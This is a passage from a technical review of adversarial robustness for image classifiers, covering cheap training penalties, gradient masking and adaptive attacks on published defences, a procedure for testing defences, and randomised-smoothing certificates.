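In the table, going from FGSM to 20-step PGD lowers the squeezed network's accuracy by 24 points and the adversarially trained network's by only 10, so more attack steps might lower the squeezed network's accuracy further. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a similar squeezed network, trained with more noise, and found that increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered its accuracy from 52.30% to 40.94%. They acknowledge that this is worse than adversarial training, but still conclude from plots of the loss around eight images that the network was not masking its gradients.

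Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, had already tested logit squeezing against a stronger attack. They trained their own networks with the penalty and noise, following Kannan and colleagues, then searched for the most damaging PGD step size and restarted the attack from many random points. Perturbations were limited to 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

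| Network | Default PGD | More and larger steps | The same, with many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, squeezing looked 11 points better than adversarial training under the default attack but was 5 points worse under the strongest one. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found many local maxima, where an attack that follows the gradient gets stuck. For some images, the attack found an adversarial example only from a lucky starting point. One run of SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, also failed to expose the problem, leaving the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy.

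The 1.7% doesn't apply to the networks of Shafahi and colleagues, which were larger and were attacked with half the budget on CIFAR-10. But their own 1,000-step test also suggests that logit squeezing isn't robust, and both papers came before AutoAttack. Anyone who wants to use logit squeezing as a replacement should assume that it fails until it withstands AutoAttack.

*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) similarly reports "enormous robustness" from training with a high temperature, a number that divides the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. The claim covers only gradient-based untargeted attacks, the ones that gradient masking defeats most easily. A network trained this way may learn very large scores, which can mask its gradients if the tester then removes the temperature.

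*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) tests a defence that needs little computation and masks parts of the input during training. The defence strongly resisted standard gradient attacks but had near-zero accuracy under the AutoAttack component whose loss ignores the scale of the scores. Adding a penalty on the variance of the scores and a term that rewards consistent predictions substantially raised that accuracy. This component alone is a weaker test than the full AutoAttack ensemble.

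### Penalising the input gradient

The same linear reasoning applies to the loss. An ℓ∞ attacker can raise it by about ε times the summed absolute gradient, so the worst-case loss is roughly

L(θ, x, y) + ε·‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁

Minimising this expression is equivalent to adversarial training if the loss is linear within the perturbation budget. This method doesn't require building adversarial examples, but it requires differentiating through a gradient, as GradAlign does.

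Earlier attempts at this penalty fell well short of adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tried it on ImageNet with a Swin Transformer, a newer kind of network than the convolutional ones in most earlier work. They weighted the ordinary loss by 0.8 and the penalty by 1.2. The robust figures below are accuracies under AutoAttack.

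| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| 3-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, training with the penalty takes 63% as long as adversarial training and reaches 92% of its robust accuracy. Raising the penalty's weight to 1.4 increased accuracy under attack by almost another point but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

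Unlike the result for logit squeezing, this one held up when checked for masking. Doubling the steps of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and adding more attacks to the ensemble lowered it by 0.08. The penalised network had 63.59% accuracy on adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained network and 54% on those made on itself, as expected when the gradients are useful.

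The penalty depends heavily on the network's activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The traditional choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. GeLU and SiLU are smooth versions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared them in a ResNet-50 under AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, robust | 3-step PGD, clean | 3-step PGD, robust |
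|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Lowering the penalty requires knowing how the input gradient changes as the weights change. With ReLU, part of that change happens in jumps that derivatives don't capture, so a training step can fail to reduce the penalty. This probably explains many of the earlier disappointing results. Training also failed on smooth networks if the learning rate started too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes.

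The penalty requires less computation than 3-step PGD training but slightly more than single-step FGSM training. Counting forward and backward passes separately, it takes five per batch, compared with eight for 3-step PGD and four for FGSM. On the same transformer, FGSM training with a random start came within 0.8 points of the penalty under 10-step PGD before it collapsed. By epoch 57, the FGSM-trained model had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The penalty ran for all 100 epochs without a collapse, so its advantage over single-step training is stability. However, these runs started from a pretrained network and took roughly a week each on eight V100 GPUs.

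The penalty is a poor choice for CIFAR-10. A small ResNet trained with it for 300 epochs reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, against 42.05% for 3-step PGD training in the same study. N-FGSM did better than either on a network of similar size, with less than a tenth of the computation.

The remaining gap to adversarial training seems to come from curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the image changes. At the unaltered images, both robust transformers had almost the same curvature, thousands of times lower than the ordinary network's. Along the direction of an attack, curvature rose much faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one, so its loss also rose faster. Training could also penalise curvature, but *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), a study of how stable explanations of a network's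 decisions are, notes that such explicit penalties add substantial computation. It lists smoother activation functions as another way to reduce curvature.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) derives small adversarial changes from the network's weights instead of from input gradients. On MNIST, its penalty takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. It matches 3-step PGD training when the ℓ2 norm of the change is at most 2% of the image's norm, but does worse for larger changes. Like the gradient penalty, it relies on the network being nearly linear around the image.

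### Adaptive weight decay

Weight decay is a penalty that most trainers already use. It adds (λ/2)·‖w‖² to the loss, where w holds all the network's weights, so one training step with learning rate τ becomes

w ← w − τ·∇L − τ·λ·w

The last term, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) varied its coefficient λ in 7-step PGD training on CIFAR-10. Small values led to robust overfitting, a decline in robust test accuracy late in training. Large values prevented this but stopped the network from fitting the training images. Even the best fixed value, 0.00089, left some overfitting.

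They concluded that the balance between the two terms matters more than λ itself. Adaptive weight decay therefore fixes the ratio r between the sizes of the decay term and the loss gradient, which Ghiasi's thesis calls DoG, and solves for λ at every step t:

r = ‖λ·w‖ / ‖∇L‖, so λₜ = r·‖∇L‖ / ‖w‖

To avoid sudden jumps, the trainer uses a running average, 0.1 times the previous average plus 0.9 times λₜ. Suppose that r = 0.022, the weights have norm 20, the gradient has norm 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and the previous average is 0.0006. One step then goes as follows:

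1. The new coefficient is 0.022 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.00055.
2. The running average becomes 0.1 × 0.0006 + 0.9 × 0.00055 = 0.000555.
3. The loss gradient moves the weights by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.
4. The decay term moves them by 0.1 × 0.000555 × 20 = 0.00111, about 2.2% as far.

If the gradient norm then doubles to 1, λₜ doubles to 0.0011 and the ratio stays near 2.2%. With a fixed λ, the ratio would fall to 1.1%. Calculating λₜ adds almost no computation because it needs only two norms and the trainer treats λₜ as a constant instead of differentiating through it.

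These are the results for 7-step PGD training of a WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255:

| Dataset | Weight decay | Weight norm | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed, λ = 0.00089 | 35.58 | 84.31% | 45.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive, r = 0.022 | 7.11 | 87.08% | 50.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fixed, λ = 0.0005 | 51.32 | 60.15% | 22.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive, r = 0.022 | 13.41 | 61.39% | 27.15% |

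Robust accuracy rose by nearly five points on both datasets, and clean accuracy rose too. On four other datasets, the gain in robust accuracy ranged from 0.5 points on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, to 6.9 on Flowers. The comparison is fair in that both versions used early stopping, and Ghiasi and colleagues tried up to twice as many settings for fixed decay as for adaptive decay. With adaptive decay, robust accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images no longer declined late in training.

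Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the smaller weights contribute to this improvement. The weight norm alone is weak evidence for this, because WideResNets use batch normalisation throughout, and multiplying all the weights in a layer followed by batch normalisation by a constant leaves the output practically unchanged. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025), a paper on a related method, cites analyses that offer another view, in which weight decay mainly speeds up and stabilises the training of modern networks.

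Some of the advantage may also come from tuning. In another CIFAR-100 test, which used ASAM, an optimiser that favours weights whose neighbours also give a low loss, adaptive decay reached 29.54% accuracy under AutoAttack without a new search for r. Fixed decay reached 22.55% with its old coefficient and 26.38% after a new search, which reduced adaptive decay's lead from 7 points to about 3. Avoiding a new search is still useful on a small budget.

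Adaptive decay is not a substitute for more training data. Adding a million generated images improved the same architecture's result on CIFAR-10 by about nine points. The extra images also curb robust overfitting, so adaptive decay may add less when they are used. Weight decay is also not a proven remedy for catastrophic overfitting, in which networks lose their robustness late in fast adversarial training. Zhao and colleagues found that a plain ℓ2 penalty on the weights did not prevent it.

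### Score and gradient penalties alongside adversarial training

Penalties on a network's scores are safer when added to adversarial training than when used in its place, because the attack steps still provide most of the robustness, but the gains are small. Kannan and colleagues penalised differences between a network's scores for an image and for its adversarial version, and reported that this raised ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. Mosbach and colleagues attacked a related model that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of the dataset, and cut its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%. When they added the penalty to full adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose by 0.2 points under attack and fell by 4.2 points on clean images.

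*Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports gains under AutoAttack of 1.65 points for a WideResNet-34-10 and 2.7 points for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The WideResNet gained only 0.45 points under 20-step PGD. A penalty that merely masked gradients would usually produce a larger gain under PGD, the weaker attack.

Label smoothing is now also used to support training on adversarial examples. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that hard training images can harm robustness and that smoothing all labels equally does not solve the problem. It proposes smoothing each label in proportion to the difficulty of its image.

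The input-gradient penalty adds little robustness to an adversarially trained network. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned their adversarially trained transformer for one epoch with the penalty applied to attacked images, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 56.12% to 56.49%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.20% to 76.62%.

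## Testing a cheap defence with attacks built against it

Many low-cost defences act when the network classifies an image rather than during training. They may filter or compress the image, resize it at random, have a generative model redraw it, or combine several predictions. Like logit squeezing, many of these test-time defences only hide adversarial examples from standard attacks, so they can seem to add robustness for almost no computation. To judge one, a tester needs an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence.

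### Three sources of gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three ways a defence can deprive attackers of a useful gradient and gives a countermeasure to each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step without a useful derivative. JPEG compression rounds numbers, for example, and the slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. Let g be the compression and f the classifier, so that the defended system computes f(g(x)). Since g(x) looks nearly the same as x, an attacker can treat g as having a slope of 1:

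∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the image goes forward through the real compression, and the attacker skips the compression only when computing the gradient. This makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. If the compression changes the image a lot, the attacker replaces it on the backward pass with a smooth function that behaves similarly.

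Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. One defence enlarges each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then pads it to 331 × 331 at a random position. This gives about 12,500 combinations, and an attack computed for one may fail on the next. The countermeasure, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over n fresh random draws at every attack step:

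∇ₓ 𝔼ₜ[ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Here each tᵢ is one random transformation. EOT can attack the defence without trying every combination of transformations. The defence's designers had attacked a small fixed set of combinations and called a wider attack "computationally impossible". EOT cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network mislabelled the image ten times out of ten.

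Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control as it is computed back through a long chain of operations. Purification, which uses a generative model to redraw the image before classifying it, often has this effect. The attacker can avoid the chain by searching only among images that the purifier should leave unchanged. Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each image with the closest one that its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found generated images of handwritten digits that were close to the originals and that the classifier mislabelled. A perfect purifier would have left these unchanged, but the real one altered them, so the researchers switched to BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of the images.

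Newer purifiers add noise to the image and have a diffusion model remove it in many small corrections, so they can combine random gradients with a long chain of computation. Each correction takes a pass through the diffusion model. With 100 corrections, classifying one image takes 100 passes. An attacker who averages 20 gradients needs 2,000 forward passes for every attack step, and must then compute or approximate the gradients back through them. A thorough test therefore takes a lot of computation, but this doesn't make the classifier more robust. Athalye and colleagues argue that a threat model shouldn't limit the attacker's computation artificially. If a purifier's designers tested it with few attack steps or few random draws, its reported robust accuracy is unreliable, however good its diffusion model is.

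### How published defences fared

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team's new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their accuracy below the claimed level.

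Designers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen newer defences from major conferences, nearly all of which the designers had already tested with some adaptive attack. They circumvented all thirteen, though they did not always reduce accuracy to zero, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results.

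The table shows six of the defences from the two studies. The first four rows come from Athalye and colleagues and the last two from Tramèr and colleagues.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The strongest of five image transformations, a group that includes JPEG compression | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
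| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, a purifier | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | CIFAR-10 | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup Inference, which blends the image with others and averages the scores | CIFAR-10 | about 57% | 43.9% |

Mixup Inference tested its blending defence by running several attacks and averaging the finished adversarial examples, but averaging failed attacks rarely produces a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in the attack and recomputed the gradient through it at every step. Against this attack, the blending added almost nothing to the 42.5% robust accuracy the network already had from its training. ME-Net's evaluation had a similar flaw. It restarted PGD from many random points but used only one random mask per gradient. Averaging each gradient over 40 masks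 cut accuracy from 35% to 15%.

Other evaluations failed because the attack maximised the wrong quantity. One defence combined a classifier with a detector for each class that could reject an image as adversarial. The designers' attack tried to fool every wrong-class detector at once, although it only needed to fool the detector for the class the classifier chose. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, which lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

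Adding a weak defence to adversarial training can make a network less robust, because the attack used in training also has to get past the defence. If masking weakens that attack, the network trains on images that are far from the worst case. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, but attacks built against it reduced this to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. Adversarially trained ME-Net kept 32%, while the same architecture without ME-Net reaches over 40%. k-Winners-Take-All, an activation function designed to break gradients, fell from a reported 50.0% with adversarial training to 0.16%. Anyone who adds a filter to a robust network should therefore compare the result with the same network trained without the filter.

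### Warning signs in a robustness table

A reader can often spot gradient masking in the published results. The first five signs below come from Athalye and colleagues and the last two from Tramèr and colleagues.

| Sign | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks succeed more often than many-step ones, or extra steps don't help | The longer attack is probably stuck at a local maximum of the loss |
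| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | The gradient is misleading, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box one can |
| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | The attack is faulty, since the attacker could replace the whole picture |
| Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses | The gradient attack is failing on images that are easy to break |
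| A much larger budget barely lowers accuracy | The attack isn't using the extra room |
| An adaptive attack does little better than one that ignores the defence | The adaptation is probably wrong |
| Two standard losses give very different results | The attack's code probably departs from the standard method |

Extra steps also stop helping once an attack has converged, so checking that warning sign requires a comparison with another attack. The last warning sign led Tramèr and colleagues to a non-standard version of PGD in one paper. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a loss based on score gaps, where they would expect a difference of a few points. The code left out the sign function, so the attack took tiny steps whenever the network was confident. The defence's designers said they had left it out intentionally.

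Black-box checks are informative only if the attack is strong. Adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network often fail to transfer, so resisting them is weak evidence of robustness. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) instead train a small substitute network on the target's outputs near the image under attack. They attack the substitute, try the result on the target, add the target's output to the training set and repeat in a smaller search region. They prove that this finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. The proof assumes that the attack on the substitute keeps succeeding and that the substitute matches the target on the substitute's training points, so a failed search doesn't show that the target is robust.

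Some defences that mask gradients show none of the first five warning signs, so a table without those signs doesn't rule out masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises treating the five signs as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise.

### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

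Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that seemed to offer leading robustness without adversarial training. It has three parts:

1. **Several resolutions.** The defence makes copies of each CIFAR image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, adds noise, small shifts and colour changes, and scales the copies back to full size. The network receives them together as one input with 12 colour channels instead of 3.
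2. **Several layers.** A small linear classifier reads the features at each of a number of intermediate layers and gives its own class scores. An attack that makes the final layer see a car may leave earlier layers seeing a dog.
3. **A guarded vote, called CrossMax.** The defence subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then each class's highest score from all the scores for that class. For each class, it keeps only the third-highest remaining score, so no single fooled layer can decide the result.

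The defence, built from a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. It classified each image in a single pass through the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan described these results as comparable with the top three models on CIFAR-10 and 5 points better than the best model on CIFAR-100. They also found that attacks on the model produced recognisable features of the target class, and hypothesised that a model with this property will be robust.

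Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and first applied two existing checks. The first, a plot of the loss around an image, showed large spikes that mostly disappeared when they fixed the randomness or averaged over it. For the second, they retrained the network's last layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. A sound attack should find one for nearly every image, but this one succeeded for only 60%.

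They then built a stronger attack in stages. All results are for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more random draws, tuned steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
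| Best result per image from this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the attack. CrossMax keeps one layer's score per class, and the chosen layer changes as the image changes, so its gradient is of little use for finding images that fool the whole ensemble. With a plain average, every layer contributes to the gradient at every step. The resulting images also fooled the real defence, so CrossMax had made adversarial examples harder to find but had not removed them.

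Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images, but the resulting sampling error of about 3 points is small compared with the drop of about 50 points on CIFAR-10. More seriously, they couldn't test the larger 72% model or the adversarially trained versions, because neither the models nor their training code was public. The larger model uses the same mechanism, so its 72% is no longer credible without a new test. The adversarially trained versions may keep some robustness from that training.

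In an early version of the re-evaluation, each stage of the attack measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, which allowed changes ten times too large. Fort found the error. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks the size of the changes and classifies the images.

Recognisable attack images turned out to be weak evidence of robustness. Attacks on adversarially trained networks often produce them, but so can attacks on networks that are easy to fool. Attacks on ME-Net also produced them.

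### A procedure for testing a defence

The failures above suggest the following order of work:

1. Write down the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows how the defence draws its random numbers, though not the numbers themselves.
2. Attack the network without the added defence. This gives the robustness that the defence has to improve on.
3. Find every step of the defence that rounds, draws random numbers or runs a long loop. Use BPDA, EOT or a search among unchanged images as appropriate, and try replacing complicated voting rules with a plain average.
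4. Choose a loss that rises only when the attack is getting closer to success. Try cross-entropy, a loss based on score gaps, and one target class at a time.
5. Increase the steps and the random draws until accuracy stops falling. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain beyond 100 draws per step, but fewer left accuracy too high.
6. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero, and run one gradient-free attack. If either shows a warning sign, return to step 3.
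7. Save the attacked images and check them with a separate program. Count an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeds.

For a randomised defence, the report should also state how many times the defence classified each image. One of the thirteen defences mislabelled unaltered images 5–10% of the time by chance, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the defence mislabelled it.

Such a test is feasible. An attack of 400 steps with 100 draws per step takes 40,000 forward-backward passes per image. On 100 images, that makes 4 million, the same number as in 80 passes over the CIFAR-10 training set or in the short 7-step PGD schedule described earlier. A builder who skips adversarial training in favour of a test-time defence may therefore use all the compute saved to test whether the defence works.

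### A noise and filter defence from 2026

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, propose adding strong random noise to the image, with a standard deviation of about 46 on the 0–255 scale, and then smoothing it with a bilateral filter. The filter replaces each colour value with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving the most weight to those that are close and similar in colour, so edges stay sharp. Both steps are applied in training and in use, so an existing network has to be retrained. They argue that the noise defeats adversarial examples in thin regions around the image, while the filter defeats those far from it.

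The filter is certainly inexpensive. Eighty repetitions take about 29 million operations, under 0.3% of what a WideResNet-28-10 needs to classify one image. Stalder and colleagues first tested the combination on a small network without adversarial training, and compared it with single-step adversarial training. These are the CIFAR-10 results at about 8/255:

| Attack | Noise and filter | Single-step adversarial training |
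|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 71.0% |
| FGSM | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| PGD with automatic step sizes, 10 steps | 47.3% | 48.1% |
| PGD with EOT, 50 steps | 30.8% | 40.3% |

In both columns of the table, one-step FGSM lowers accuracy more than the 10-step attack does, which is the first warning sign. Single-step training has no randomness or filter to hide its gradients, so the 10-step attack was probably too weak. The 50-step attack lowers accuracy by 8 points for single-step training and by 16.5 for the noise and filter. Even this attack averaged only two gradients per step, compared with 40 for ME-Net and up to 100 for the multi-resolution ensemble. The 30.8% accuracy of the noise and filter is therefore likely to fall further, and it is already well below the result for single-step training.

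The combination looks better on top of full adversarial training. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images scored 64.40% under AutoAttack without the defence and 73.08% with it. A version of AutoAttack that uses EOT lowered the defended model's score to 70.9%. The undefended baseline is also low, as Stalder and colleagues acknowledge. Wang and colleagues got 67.31% from the same architecture and amount of data. Using their baseline and the EOT result reduces the gain from almost 9 points to 3.6.

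Their largest network reached 74.32% accuracy under standard AutoAttack, 0.6 points above the best model from Bartoldson and colleagues, with about 35% of the training computation. With EOT, it scored 73.00%, below that model's 73.71%. If the 73.00% is accurate, it would still be a very good result for that much computation.

Stalder and colleagues also built an adaptive attack, which leaves out the noise and computes gradients through the filter alone. This only approximates an attack on the full defence, because a bilateral filter changes its weights according to the noisy colours, so the average of many filtered noisy images differs from the filtered clean image. Stalder and colleagues treat the two as equal because the noise averages to zero, which would be correct for a filter that took fixed weighted averages. The attack ran for at most 10 steps. The defence still helped against it,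 but lost the unusually large advantage it had shown at higher budgets. Stalder and colleagues suspect that gradient masking by the filter had caused that advantage.

A convincing test would average 40 to 100 gradients per step for several hundred steps, use BPDA for the filter, and craft attacks on a copy with fewer filter repetitions. Until someone runs such a test, 70.9% and 73.00% are best treated as loose upper bounds. A builder could reasonably try the method on an adversarially trained network, but shouldn't use it in place of adversarial training.

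Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, propose a different defence that needs no retraining. Once a detector has flagged an image, their method attacks it again until the label changes, assuming that an adversarial example lies just across the border from its true class. They report consistent results against various attacks, but acknowledge that images far from the border are harder to correct. An adaptive attacker would aim to produce such images. Tramèr and colleagues defeated a detector that relied on a similar assumption by making adversarial examples whose class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector caught none of them.

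### Automating the attack

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can test every defence thoroughly, because for any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust. One such tool, AutoAttack, had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied. On two of these it only partly succeeded, while their own attacks broke the defence completely. It also can't be applied directly to many defences that reject suspicious images. On the multi-resolution ensemble, AutoAttack fooled the CIFAR-100 model on 52% of images, while the adaptive attack fooled it on more than 85%.

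This argument applies to a fixed program, but an AI agent that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it is closer to a human tester. Zhang and colleagues needed only known techniques to break the ensemble, and they describe such work as mainly applying those techniques rigorously, so it looks suitable for automation. A separate program could easily verify an agent's successful attacks by checking each image's size and label, but a failed attack would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have made any of the human testers' mistakes described above.

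## Computing a robustness certificate

A robustness certificate rules out adversarial examples, including those that a strong attack can miss. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of such a miss from MNIST. With ε = 0.1, PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts could not fool a small network on an image of an eight, but an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two.

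### What a certificate guarantees

Let F(x) be the label that a classifier gives to image x. A certificate of radius R is a proof that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ R

The proof covers one classifier, one image and one norm. Attackers can make images that receive certificates for wrong labels, as the next section explains. A certificate also doesn't show whether someone altered the image before it reached the classifier, but if the alteration was no larger than R, the original image lies within the certified radius, so the alteration did not change the label.

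The largest certifiable radius is the distance from x to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently. Exact methods can check a given radius without error, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) noted that nobody had scaled them beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. The methods below are conservative, so the radius they certify may be smaller than the true distance.

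### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a new classifier g that takes a vote over noisy copies of the image:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(x + η) = c ), where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Lecuyer and colleagues first used this to certify an ImageNet classifier, and Cohen and colleagues proved the best possible radius for it. If f gives the top label with probability at least p, then g gives that label everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

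R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. It is 0 at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

The proof considers the worst base classifier that fits the known vote. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The vote for the top label falls fastest if f gives that label to everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the cloud moves straight towards the boundary. For a fraction p of the original cloud to lie on the correct side, the boundary must be σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the move, the top label's probability is

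Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Any other base classifier with the same vote does at least as well, so the radius holds for all of them. It is also the largest radius that the vote alone can justify, because the flat-boundary classifier really does change its label just beyond it.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64, which is somewhat larger than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. A change of 0.5 could reduce the top label's share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority.

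Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling:

1. Classify n₀ noisy copies of the image, typically 100, and note the most common label.
2. Classify n fresh noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound p that is too high with probability at most α, typically 0.001.
4. If p is above 0.5, return the label and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

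Step 2 needs fresh copies because a label may win a small vote partly by luck, and reusing the same votes would count that luck as evidence. For the example's bound of 0.9, f has to give the top label to about 90.3% of the 100,000 copies.

The certificate is therefore only very probably correct. With α = 0.001, certifying 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average.

The abstention rule is also stricter than necessary when the votes are spread over many labels. If the top label has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, a more general version of the theorem gives a radius of 0.29 at σ = 0.5, but the procedure abstains because it treats the other 55% as votes for a single label.

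Classifying an image without certifying it takes far fewer noisy copies, because only the most common label has to be identified. A statistical test compares the top two labels, and the classifier abstains if chance could explain the difference. With 100 votes split between two labels and α = 0.001, the leading label needs at least 67. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that the classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise these rates without leaving the certified radius by pushing the vote close to a tie, because the certificate rules out a change in g's label but doesn't ensure that a small sample will identify that label.

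### Why the number of samples caps the radius

Suppose that all n copies get the same label. The true probability could still be slightly below 1, and the lower bound is α^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 this is 0.99993, since a rival label with a share of 7 in 100,000 would still go unseen once in a thousand tries. Φ⁻¹ of that number is 3.81, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.9. No image can get a larger one with these settings, even if the classifier gives the same label to every possible input. More samples help only slowly:

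| Copies, all with the same label | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

The cap on the certified radius grows in proportion to the noise level σ, but more noise also hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network on noisy images for each σ. With σ = 0.25, clean accuracy was 67% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%. With σ = 1.0, clean accuracy was 44% and certified accuracy at radius 3.0 was 12%. Larger images remain recognisable under more noise, so smoothing can certify larger ℓ2 radii on them.

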